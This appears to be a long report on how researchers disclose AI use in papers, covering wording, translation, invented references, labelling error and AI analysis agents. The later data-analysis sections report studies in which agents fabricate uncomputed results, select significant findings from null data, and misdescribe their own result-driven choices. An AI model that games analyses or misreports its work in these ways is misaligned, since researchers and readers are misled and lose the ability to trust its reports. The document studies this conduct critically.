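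Combining the purposes could also make the information readers need for trust less accurate, because an author who expects a hiring committee to read the statement has a reason to play down AI's part in the analysis. It would be better to describe the transcription and the code in the methods section, and to put the origin of the hypothesis beside the CRediT roles, where the team could name the person responsible for conceptualization and add that the hypothesis came from a chatbot. Separation only reduces the problem, because a committee can still read the methods section.

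## Text: wording, translation, references and argument

Help with wording is the only AI use that journals commonly exempt from disclosure. The exemption makes sense only if AI can change a paper's words without changing its claims. Correcting spelling meets that condition, but supplying the reasoning doesn't, because the AI then produces the claims along with the words. Restructuring, translation, drafting from notes or from a prompt, and summarising literature are harder cases that fall in between.

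### Polishing

Hosseini and colleagues make the fullest case for leaving polishing out of disclosures. They argue that language tools no longer earn credit, as discussed earlier, and give two other reasons concerning precision and bias.

They argue that a disclosure would help a reader judge a particular sentence only if it named the tool, the prompt and the sentence. Nobody keeps a log like that for a thesaurus, and writing takes too much concentration for authors to keep one for AI. No journal could enforce a rule requiring one either, because editors can't always detect AI text.

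Disclosing language help may bias editors and reviewers, because it suggests that the author's first language isn't English, and some studies have found prejudice against such authors. Compulsory disclosure would then hurt the people AI editing helps most. Hosseini and colleagues would replace it with a voluntary checkbox at submission, listing uses such as grammar checks and style enhancement. Nobody outside the author team would see it until the article is published.

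The precision argument works against sentence-by-sentence disclosure but not against coarser disclosure. Authors who keep the draft they gave the chatbot can compare it with the edited version in seconds with ordinary software. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* already advises authors to keep tracked changes or annotated drafts as evidence of how they reviewed AI output. The reading team could report in one sentence that one member checked the comparison for altered claims, which is more useful to a reader than the name of the tool.

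The enforcement argument would also exempt paragraphs that AI wrote from scratch, since detectors are no better at spotting those, yet Hosseini and colleagues don't exempt them. Journals also ask authors about payments from industry, which editors can rarely verify.

Bias is a good reason to hide the disclosure from reviewers. But it doesn't show that disclosure should be voluntary, because a journal could make disclosure compulsory and still hide it.

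### The line between revising and generating

Hosseini and colleagues accept that revising text can shade into generating it. They think people can still tell the two apart, because a model delivers what users request, whether that is better grammar or new sentences.

This makes the author's request the test for disclosure, but models sometimes do more than they are asked. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every reference, but the journal's editor still queried one. The chatbot had added a work that doesn't exist, Topaz told 林 (2026) for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. A psychologist similarly told Retraction Watch in March 2026 that the real sources were stored in a reference manager, but each round of refining the draft introduced invented ones.

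*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports some evidence on the other side. Ten models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses when they weren't asked for any, so every invented reference followed a request to cite. But authors usually ask a model to revise a draft that already contains references, which may be a different case.

AI can also change the meaning of a sentence without inventing anything. Hosseini and colleagues give an example in a note, supplied by a reviewer of their paper. An author asks AI to shorten "we didn't find any difference between male and female participants" and gets "no difference was found across genders". The study recorded sex, but the new sentence reports on gender. Hosseini and colleagues rightly reply that authors must check revised text, but a reader who sees only the final sentence can't tell whether they did.

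The disclosure exemption for AI editing should depend on what the editing changed. If it changed no claims and added no references, the authors have nothing to disclose that would affect trust. They can know this only by comparing the versions, so authors who accept a chatbot's revision unread don't qualify, even if they asked only for minor edits.

The case for the exemption is weakest in the humanities. Weaver and colleagues noted that a changed phrase can change an argument in philosophy, and in literary studies or history the writing is often a large part of the contribution. Hosseini and colleagues allow for disciplines where "writing is the hallmark of originality", but they make disclosure voluntary there too. A historian who relied heavily on AI for the prose would have the most to lose from disclosing it, and could choose not to. In those fields the credit argument alone seems enough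 to justify compulsory disclosure.

### Restructuring

AI can change an argument by moving a sentence without rewording it. Suppose the reading team's draft opens its results by saying that schools chose whether to join. A chatbot asked to improve the flow moves that sentence to the limitations section, eight pages later. Readers now see the higher scores first and may decide what caused them before learning that the schools selected themselves.

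Elsevier wants authors to disclose substantive changes that AI makes to the organisation of a text, but Resnik and Hosseini, whose view Hosseini and colleagues endorse, count editing for organisation as insubstantial, along with grammar and spelling. Elsevier is closer to the truth, because where a caveat appears affects how much weight readers give it. Moving a paragraph of background doesn't have that effect, and a rule can hardly list every kind of move, so the practical test for disclosure is whether AI moved anything that limits or supports a main claim.

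### Translation

Policies differ on how to treat translation. Wellcome and UKRI class it as a minimal use, while Elsevier asks authors to disclose it and to have the output checked by someone who understands both languages and the science.

AI translation changes every word of a text, and languages express degrees of certainty differently. Suppose the reading team wrote in its German draft, "Das Programm dürfte die Leseleistung verbessert haben", meaning that the programme has probably improved reading. Translating the verb as "may have improved" would weaken the claim, while "improved" would present a probable effect as a finding. Because both translations are fluent English, neither looks like an error.

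Translated quotations are even riskier. A teacher who says "Das Programm ist schon gut" is usually conceding a point before a "but". A literal translation, "The programme is already good", turns this into praise. Readers of the English paper can check the claims in the prose against the tables, but they can't check the quotations because they don't have the German.

The funders have a partial defence, because most of the damage from a bad translation of a grant application falls on the applicants, who have every reason to check it, while a bad translation of a paper misleads its readers. Still, Wellcome's list is hard to defend on its own terms. It counts a generated abstract as substantive use, yet an applicant can check an abstract against the application in five minutes. Checking a translation of the whole application takes hours and a good command of English, which the applicants who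 most need a translation are least likely to have.

The concern about bias is also stronger for translation than for polishing, because disclosing translation reveals outright that the authors wrote in another language. Hosseini and colleagues define writing assistance as revising for grammar, style and readability. They don't discuss translation, but their proposal to delay disclosure until publication would suit it well.

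A sensible rule would treat translated quotations separately from the rest of the paper. The quotations are data, so the methods section should say who or what translated them, and the authors should publish the originals. For the rest, it is enough to disclose after review that AI translated the draft and that a named author who reads both languages checked the claims. Posting the original draft online would be better than either statement, because any bilingual reader could then check the translation.

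### Drafting from notes and from a prompt

When AI drafts from notes, the authors supply the claims and AI writes the sentences that connect them. The reading team's notes might list two facts, that programme schools scored higher and that their pupils read more at home. AI has to connect these facts, and if it writes "because", the paper contains an explanation that nobody on the team proposed.

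Hosseini and colleagues would not exempt prose that AI wrote from a researcher's notes, since they count expanding existing text as generation. STOC's 2027 *Call for Papers* probably wouldn't either, as it exempts only minor improvements to the authors' own text. This seems right, but authors know what was in their notes and can fairly easily strike out any "because" or "therefore" that goes beyond them. A disclosure could say that AI wrote the prose from the authors' notes and that the authors removed claims the notes didn't contain.

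When a model drafts text from a prompt alone, the team has no notes to check the text against. If the team types "write a discussion section for a study showing that a reading programme raised scores", the model supplies the claims, the reasons and possibly the references. Hosseini and colleagues object that models build such text from earlier publications, which makes it hard to tell whose ideas it contains.

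Conferences are becoming more permissive. FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, banned AI-generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) allows authors to create content with AI if they disclose substantive uses, including generating ideas. This makes the wording of the disclosure more important. "AI drafted the discussion" could describe a paragraph that restates the results or one that adds six outside facts, but only the second gives readers much to check. Authors would help readers more by saying where the facts and references came from.

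### References

A reference is evidence, even though it looks like formatting, because it tells readers that a work exists and supports the sentence it follows. In July 2026, the journal PNAS retracted a commentary because most of its dozen or so references could not be traced. The authors said they had used Microsoft's Copilot only to turn a list of database numbers into formatted references, and had not checked the output. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports the case and adds that an AI-generated figure also broke the journal's rules. Almost any disclosure rule that exempts formatting would have exempted this use of Copilot.

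Several teams have tried to count invented references in the literature. After the experience with the chatbot, Topaz led the largest biomedical audit, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. The team screened about 2.5 million open-access papers. A language model did part of the screening, and people validated the results. Topaz puts the system's accuracy at 91%. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the results with those of *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used a different method.

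Zhao and colleagues searched for the title of every reference in 2.5 million papers, first in two large open databases and then, if it was missing, in Google Scholar. Some real works always fail such a search because of odd formatting or poor indexing. The share of references that failed was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated it as the normal error rate and attributed the later excess to AI. This method estimates how many references AI invented but does not identify which ones.

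Other counts cover single fields. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) covers NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers three language technology conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers computing education research and relies on cautious manual checking.

| Count | Papers examined | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
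| Topaz's audit | 2.5 million biomedical papers | 4,046, in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 had one in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in four collections, three of them preprint servers | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 | At least 53 papers affected, about 1% |
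| Sakai and colleagues | All papers at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | Nearly 300 papers affected, half of them at EMNLP 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers published by the ACM | 30, in 14 papers. At the SIGCSE 2026 symposium, 2.3% of papers affected |

The two big studies disagree widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in its whole corpus from the same archive. Topaz's team counted only references that it could individually identify as fabricated, so it must have missed some. Zhao and colleagues may have counted some failures unrelated to AI, though they think their figure is too low because they looked only at titles.

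When invented references are rare, even small errors in the method can produce more false cases than real ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examines 50 survey papers about language models. The study's first version reported that 17% of their references were invented, but the rate was about 0.14% once the references were taken directly from the papers' source files. In computing education, too, most suspicious references were real works with garbled details. The rise in invented references since 2023 is better supported than any single total because it appears in both large studies.

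AI is probably the main cause of the rise in invented references, but not the only one. Zhao and colleagues found more of them in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. Topaz also blames paper mills, which sell fake research, and journals that don't check references. Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that invented references are older than chatbots.

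The newest models rarely invent references. In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which hardly ever invented a reference, though some other models still did. Biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, by Topaz's account, so the counts of fake references for early 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2025. The counts should fall unless many authors keep using older or cheaper tools.

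Journals can do more about invented references by checking them than by requiring disclosure. Elsevier requires authors to declare AI that selects, collates, generates or edits references. The PNAS paper could truthfully have included that declaration, and most of its references would still have been invented. A search for each title would have caught them, whoever or whatever compiled the list. According to 李 and 梅, the *Science* journals already run automated checks. Most others apparently don't, or don't act on the results. Zhao and colleagues found that, among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had no correction or retraction.

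### Literature summaries

Looking up a title doesn't show whether the work supports the claim; somebody has to read it. Zhao and colleagues consider real sources cited for claims they don't support to be the more common problem, and a much harder one to detect.

A literature summary consists almost entirely of reports of what other people observed. Suppose the reading team asked AI to summarise 40 earlier studies of reading programmes, and the summary included the claim that most found gains for struggling readers. That claim works as data in the team's argument. Readers could check it by reading all 40 papers, but they won't. They also can't see which studies AI left out, a problem Mirończuk raised about reference lists.

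Invented references matter more in review articles, because clinical guidelines draw on them. In Topaz's audit, the rate of invented references was about 57% higher in reviews than in other papers. Topaz suggests that reviews' long reference lists hide errors and that researchers most often use AI to summarise literature.

Wellcome counts using AI to compare literature as substantive, while Elsevier lists summarising literature in preparation for writing as an appropriate use. The two positions are compatible, since a use can be acceptable and still need disclosure. Readers mainly need to know whether a person read the sources. If a disclosure reads "AI summarised the studies, and two authors read all 40", they have little to worry about. If the authors read only the abstracts, or nothing, readers should check the studies before relying on the summary.

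### Arguments and proofs

Readers can assess some arguments more fully from the page than others. A valid mathematical proof holds whatever else is true of the world. The reading team's causal argument could be reasonable at every step and still fail if the programme schools had all hired an extra reading teacher that year. Somebody who knew the schools might have thought to check for this, but nothing in the data file would prompt a model to do so. The argument's origin therefore still matters.

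AI use may not matter at all for a proof. Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. Readers still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, which usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

However, most proofs reach reviewers in ordinary prose. STOC requires proofs that let others fully verify the main claims, but committee members read past the first twelve pages only at their discretion. For the 2026 conference, STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* offered authors a tool based on Google's Gemini to check for technical mistakes before submission. An unformalised proof can be checked but isn't always, and knowing its origin can still help reviewers decide where to spend their time.

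### Why STOC wants a video

STOC's 2027 rules ask for an author video, which wouldn't be needed if correctness were all that mattered. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The committee is worried partly about the number of submissions. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600, against about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the public list shows 1,665. It is also worried about the conference itself. Researchers meet there to learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions about a theorem doesn't help them do that, even if the theorem is true.

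A proof can be correct before people understand it, as happened with the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, along with a version in Lean, but understanding it took longer. According to Aaronson in *Podcast about the Topic*, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, studied the proof with several leading experts and GPT-6 Astra, then explained it in whiteboard talks. Aaronson thinks Moshkovitz now probably understands it as well as anyone does.

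The example also counts a little against STOC's rule, because the person who explained the proof hadn't produced it. A theorem doesn't need an author who understands it if somebody else will work to understand and explain it. But few of the 1,665 submissions will attract as much attention as the Unique Games Conjecture did, so if the authors don't understand an ordinary paper's result, perhaps nobody will.

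The video is supplementary, and reviewers don't have to watch it. It can't add claims, correct errors or fill gaps in the proof. Yet STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. That is a severe penalty to base on weak evidence. Reviewers can't question the speaker, only one author has to appear, and AI may help to organise the presentation, so a diligent author could rehearse an explanation without understanding much of it. Nervous speakers, and those working in a second language, may do worse than they deserve. A short live conversation would be better evidence, but with this many papers it would take the committee hundreds of hours.

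STOC still asks for disclosure, and the explanation of its policies suggests an "AI methodology" paragraph in every paper, even if the authors used no AI. Knowing where a proof came from is useful even when nobody doubts it. If a model found the construction by itself, the authors may not know why it works or what else the model tried, and a reader with questions may do better to ask whoever has studied it since. Lean also checks only the theorem and its proof, so it can't confirm that the result is new or that the introduction describes earlier work fairly. If AI wrote the introduction, readers have the same reason to check it as any other AI literature summary.

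## Data, images and analysis

When AI changes a claim in a paper's text, a careful reader may notice that the new claim contradicts the tables. Changes to the data carry through to the tables and leave no such contradiction, so readers have to rely on the disclosure. But "AI helped to prepare the data" could describe anything from deleting blank rows to inventing participants.

### Seven ways AI enters data

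| What AI does | Example from a reading study | What readers take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Invents data | Writes scores for pupils who don't exist | That the events happened at all |
| Simulates data openly | Generates imaginary schools to test the regression | That the simulation is realistic enough for its purpose |
| Alters data | Sharpens a photograph of a handwritten test | That the change added and removed nothing important |
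| Fills gaps | Estimates scores for absent pupils | That absent pupils resemble the pupils behind the estimates |
| Cleans data | Deletes duplicates and impossible values | That the deleted records were errors |
| Transcribes | Turns recordings into text | That the text matches the recording |
| Labels | Sorts passages under themes | That the labeller applied each theme correctly, and equally well in every group |

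Disclosing AI use doesn't make invented data acceptable, but authors don't always know that their data are invented. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had language models analyse real data sets without supervision. In pilot runs, some models confidently reported results they had never computed, and others repeated the published findings of a well-known study instead of analysing the data. Readers therefore rely on a paper's authors to check the reported numbers against the code's output.

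It is normal science to test a method on openly simulated data. Researchers generate data for which they know the right answer and check whether the method finds it. Simulated people are more doubtful as evidence. If the reading team asked a chatbot to answer its questions as 200 teachers would, the answers would be good data about the chatbot. To use them as evidence about teachers, the team would have to compare them with real teachers' answers and report the comparison.

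Alteration is mostly a concern with images. Brightening a whole photograph changes every part of it by the same rule, and anyone with the original can repeat the step. A generative tool that sharpens a blurred photograph adds detail the camera never recorded, based on other images. It might turn a pupil's smudged 3 into a clear 8, and the person marking the test would then be more confident about the digit than the smudge justified. That is a good reason for Elsevier's ban on AI changes to primary research images. Where a journal allows such changes, disclosing that AI enhanced an image doesn't help readers tell which details are real, so authors should also publish the original.

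The reading team's AI filled in 8% of the test scores. Nobody can check those estimates, but readers can work out how much errors in them could affect the result. If 8% of the programme schools' scores were filled in, and those were 5 points too high on average, they would raise the schools' mean score by 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 points. If the programme's reported gain were 2 points, the estimates would have to be 25 points too high to account for all of it. Readers need the share of filled-in scores in each group to do this calculation, because 8% overall could mean 2% in the comparison schools and 14% in the programme schools. The team should also report the result without the filled-in scores. Unless its analysis accounts for the uncertainty in the estimates, they will be treated as real scores and the result will look more precise than it is.

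Data cleaning can change a sample a good deal. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex, two AI agents that write and run code on their own, to reproduce a published study of immigration and support for the welfare state. In the 1996 survey data, a household income of 999,996 meant that the person hadn't answered. Neither the original paper nor its supplement explained how the researchers had handled those rows or made three other choices about the sample. The agents handled these choices differently from run to run, and their samples varied by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome. The original researchers' code showed how they had made all four choices, so for data cleaning, the script is a better disclosure than a description of it.

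### Missing words in transcripts

A transcript can read smoothly even when words are missing. *InterView-C* (2026) tested several speech recognition systems on survey interviews held through avatars in virtual reality. The systems typically missed 13–23% of one-word answers, most of which were "yes", "no" or a point on a rating scale. Systems that transcribed stretches of detected speech missed at most 1% of lines with ten or more words. Depending on the system, 62–87% of number words appeared in the transcript.

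On full recordings, the speech model Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 44.5% and inserted about 25 passages an hour that weren't in the human-corrected transcripts. On only the parts that contained speech, its error rate was 8.0%. The disclosure "We transcribed the interviews with Whisper large-v3" would be true in both cases, so readers couldn't tell from it which way the model had been used.

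Only one person corrected each reference transcript, so it is unclear how closely two people would have agreed. Survey interviews are a hard test because many of the answers are short. Transcripts of teachers talking at length about their pupils would lose fewer words. Still, a teacher's "No" when asked whether pupils read more at home matters as much as a paragraph would. The overall error rate can be low even when the transcripts lose one "no" in six, so a useful disclosure would list errors in short answers and numbers separately.

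### A difference that does not exist

Labelling turns text into numbers that a regression can use. Suppose the reading team has 1,000 interview passages from comparison schools and 1,000 from programme schools, and AI marks each passage in which a teacher reports that pupils read more at home. In each group, 30% of the passages actually contain such a report, and the AI finds 90% of them. It also wrongly marks 10% of the other passages from comparison schools and 20% of those from programme schools, perhaps because teachers in the programme keep mentioning its take-home books.

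| | Comparison schools | Programme schools |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that truly report more reading | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, marked by the AI | 270 | 270 |
| Other passages wrongly marked | 70 of 700 | 140 of 700 |
| Rate the paper reports | 34% | 41% |

The paper would report a statistically significant 7-point difference that does not exist. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups were really alike. Here it would be about 0.1% if the passages are treated as independent, which is below the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Labelling more passages would only make the false result look stronger.

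Readers could see this and correct the result themselves if the team published the AI's error rates for each group. The statement "AI was used for coding" would not reveal it, and neither would the AI's overall accuracy of 86.5%, which many readers would accept. If *s* is the share of true cases the AI finds and *f* is the share of other passages it wrongly marks, the true rate is (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). This gives (34 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 30%, for the comparison schools and (41 − 20) / (90 − 20), also 30%, for the programme schools. If the team published only the average *f* of 15%, the same correction would give about 25% and 35%, and the false difference would grow from 7 points to 9.

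To estimate these error rates, people have to label some of the passages by hand without seeing the AI's labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5–10% of the texts, which would be too few here. Even 10% would include only about 70 passages per group that don't report more reading, and the 10-point gap between the two values of *f* would have a margin of error of about 12 points. With 300 hand-labelled passages from each group, the margin falls to about 7 points. Readers therefore need the number of hand-labelled passages as well as the error rates.

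Errors that differ between groups can distort an estimate more than a larger number of random errors. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug had a true effect of 1.0 on the statistical scale used. A labeller with 85% accuracy and purely random errors led to an estimate of about 0.62. Two others had almost 94% accuracy, but one missed more cases among treated patients, which led to an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed more among untreated patients, which led to 1.43.

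### How often AI labels change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors matter in practice. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science that already had labels from people or other sources. One task was to class sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested for 2,361 differences between two groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test with the existing labels and again with the labels from each model and prompt. They counted an AI-based conclusion as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the existing labels showed none, missed a difference that the existing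 labels showed, or reversed its direction.

The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%, while random guessing would have been wrong in about 62%. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the differences that didn't exist appeared significant, and 36% of the real ones disappeared or changed direction. On one task, some labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

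Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that come from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. It is easy to do on purpose, since a researcher choosing among the models and prompts in their study could have made 94% of the non-existent differences look significant and hidden 98% of the real ones.

The 31% figure treats a conclusion as wrong even if the p-value only moves from 4% to 6%, and a second team of human labellers would also push some results across the 5% threshold. However, Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stay largely stable when they allow for uncertainty in the reference labels. The models they tested are from the GPT-4o generation. Larger models did better, though the gains shrank as size increased. Today's models would probably do better still, but it is hard to say by how much.

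Researchers who used only 100 human labels found a significant difference in about 10% of cases where none existed, compared with 30–38% for those who used AI labels without correction. Some statistical methods combine a small human-labelled sample with a large AI-labelled one. The best of these reduced false positives to the usual 5%, but such methods could increase the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points.

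### Several models, or the next one

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) is more optimistic. It acknowledges that the models are opaque and probabilistic, but recommends checking whether a finding holds when several models label the data. This check works best if the models make different mistakes. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that models are biased in different directions, so switching models halfway through a project could reverse its conclusion.

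Comparing models works less well if they share a weakness. Yang and Wang reanalysed a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American elementary schools, in which trained people had scored the pupils' essays. The human scores gave an effect size of 0.44. Eight language models then scored the same essays. Every model's scores showed a significant benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. A team that ran all eight would have correctly concluded that the programme worked but, assuming the human scores are the better guide, underestimated its effect by at least a fifth. The model whose scores agreed best with the human ones didn't give the closest estimate.

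In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers publish their prompts and analysis plan in advance, then run the study on the next suitable model to be released, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. In their tests with 20 models, a manipulation that had worked on one model failed on the next about 73% of the time. The method protects better against deliberate tuning than against honest error, because a new model can also mislabel data.

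Even without any tuning, readers need the exact prompt. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning but different wording can produce quite different labels, especially when the task calls for interpretation.

### What rerunning the code can't show

Sharing code makes an analysis much easier for others to repeat. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave their two agents the original code, both reproduced the published estimates exactly. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of them exactly. From the written methods alone, the agents got the direction and significance of roughly 70–80% of the estimates right.

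Rerunning code will expose a bug, but it won't show that a result was luck, because the same code and data will produce the same result. Suppose AI runs 20 independent tests on the reading data for effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. If the paper reports only a false positive, its code will still run without errors and its p-value will be calculated correctly. Real analyses of one data set overlap, so the chance for 20 of them would usually be lower. But AI can run hundreds in an afternoon, and the final script won't show the ones left out of the paper.

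Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether agents select results in this way. They simulated data from a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, which were measured after six and twelve months. They encouraged the agents to explore the data and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 data sets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

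The researchers then ran GPT-6-Luna's finished programs on thousands of new data sets, where only about 4–6% of the results were significant, as expected by chance. The code was sound, and a reviewer who reran it on the original data would have got the same false finding each time.

That request encourages the agent to search among possible outcomes and methods. Fixing both in advance would have left much less room for this. But researchers often give agents open-ended tasks, and Gunsilius and colleagues point out that this flexibility is part of what makes agents useful.

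They also propose a correction that wouldn't work with a human analyst. Because an agent is a program, researchers can rerun it with the same prompt on random portions of the data and count how often it picks the same analysis. If it does so mostly when that analysis looks significant, it was selecting on the result. In the simulated trials, the correction reduced false positives from 98% to about 5%, but it took 640 reruns per analysis and weakened the test. With 240 reruns, the corrected test detected a modest real effect about half the time, compared with 79% for a test planned in advance. The correction also assumes that nobody rewrote the prompt after seeing the first results, so readers would still need to know how many versions of the prompt the researchers tried.

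### The same data, different answers

Different agents also reach different conclusions from the same data even when no one asks for a striking result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one fund and disagreed about as much as human teams do. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found differences even between runs with identical settings, and advises researchers to run each analysis many times with models from at least two providers. If a paper reports only one run, readers can't tell how much the result would vary across others.

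The wording of the request can shift that range. Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 agent runs on three data sets, with questions such as whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to encouraging the agent to search hard for support. From one extreme to the other, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. Excluding the third of runs that an AI auditor rejected as unsound narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

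Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results in favour of the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, because it left out the rule for judging the hypothesis from the estimates. The error was in the argument rather than the analysis, so a reader who reran the code would have found nothing wrong with the numbers.

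Some of these effects fade as models improve. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing political personas reported opposing findings from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. But GPT-6-Luna also found an effect in 97 of 99 empty data sets, so a model's resistance to one kind of steering is little evidence that it will resist another.

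An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a log of what it did. In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna survey data from 46 countries and asked for the most compelling finding about immigration and welfare. The model ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", though it had described the extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Reruns showed that it was about 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was significant as when it was not. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 1.2% to 3.0%, which weakened the evidence for the finding but did not overturn it.

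A checklist of analytic choices can't replace the log either. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work didn't fit the list they had drawn up, and at least one of the unlisted choices changed a conclusion. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a log of everything the agent tried with a final test on data the agent never saw. A result that came from a lucky search will probably fail that test.

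### What to disclose for each use

| AI use | What a useful disclosure contains |
|---|---|
| Open simulation | The code or prompts that generated the data, and a comparison with real data if the simulation stands in for people |
| Altering images or records | The original files and each step applied to them |
| Filling gaps | The share of filled-in values in each group, the method, and the main result without them |
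| Cleaning | The script, and the number of records it removed or changed in each group |
| Transcription | The model, version and settings, the number of recordings that people checked, and error rates that count short answers and numbers separately |
| Labelling | The model version and full prompts, the size of the hand-labelled validation sample and how the team drew it, both error rates for each group, and results from the other models and prompts the team tried |
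| Analysis | The data and code, the prompts, the number of runs, the logs of all of them, and which analyses the team planned in advance |

Most of this can go in an online supplement. The methods section of the reading study could cover the labelling in one sentence, stating that a named model labelled 2,000 passages, that two authors labelled 600 of them without seeing its answers, and that the model wrongly marked 10% of the other passages from comparison schools and 20% of those from programme schools. Readers could then see that the 7-point difference is probably spurious.

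Sharing data and logs is harder for some studies than for others. The reading team can publish its regression code, but teachers who spoke in confidence may not want strangers to hear the recordings, and an agent's log could quote them by name. If the team withholds the recordings and the log, readers have only the error rates to judge by, so the team should also say who did the hand-labelling and whether they knew which schools the passages came from.

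## What researchers expect, what they disclose and what disclosure costs

Few authors disclose anything close to that much. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found a disclosure in only 2.5% of 2,046 articles. According to *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, those few authors usually named the tool and accepted responsibility but wrote little about how they had used AI. Journals can ask for more, but what authors disclose also depends on what they think they owe readers and what they fear will happen if they are honest.

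### What computer scientists expect

Mohapatra and Pruthi compared computer science conferences' rules on disclosing AI use with what researchers expect and what authors disclose. Of 65 leading conferences, 35 had an AI disclosure policy, and 29 of them borrowed closely from the policies of the field's four main societies. None of the four societies specifies what details a disclosure should contain.

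The 109 survey respondents rated how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95. The table gives the ratings for nine of them, with the role each task would most often play.

| Task given to AI | Main role | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data sets | Data | 4.02 |
| Proposing new hypotheses | Idea | 3.54 |
| Translating a paper | Wording | 3.31 |
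| Cleaning and reformatting data | Data | 3.24 |
| Creating or modifying figures | Depends on the figure | 3.00 |
| Creating or editing code | Analysis | 2.96 |
| Transcribing recordings | Data | 2.93 |
| Finding relevant literature | Depends on the use | 2.46 |
| Editing for readability | Wording | Below 2.5 |

Only three tasks averaged "usually necessary": generating synthetic data, proposing hypotheses and developing theoretical models. The five that averaged "rarely necessary" all concern presentation or finding literature. The other 13 fell in between.

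Researchers treat roles differently, but role explains only part of the pattern. Synthetic data and transcripts are both data, yet their ratings differ by more than a point, perhaps because a model makes up synthetic data but is only supposed to transcribe a recording. Translation affects wording, yet researchers rated it higher than code. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that both translation and data cleaning can introduce subtle errors.

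Respondents also rated hypotheses well above code, the reverse of what we would expect if they were thinking only about trust. Presumably they were thinking about credit as well.

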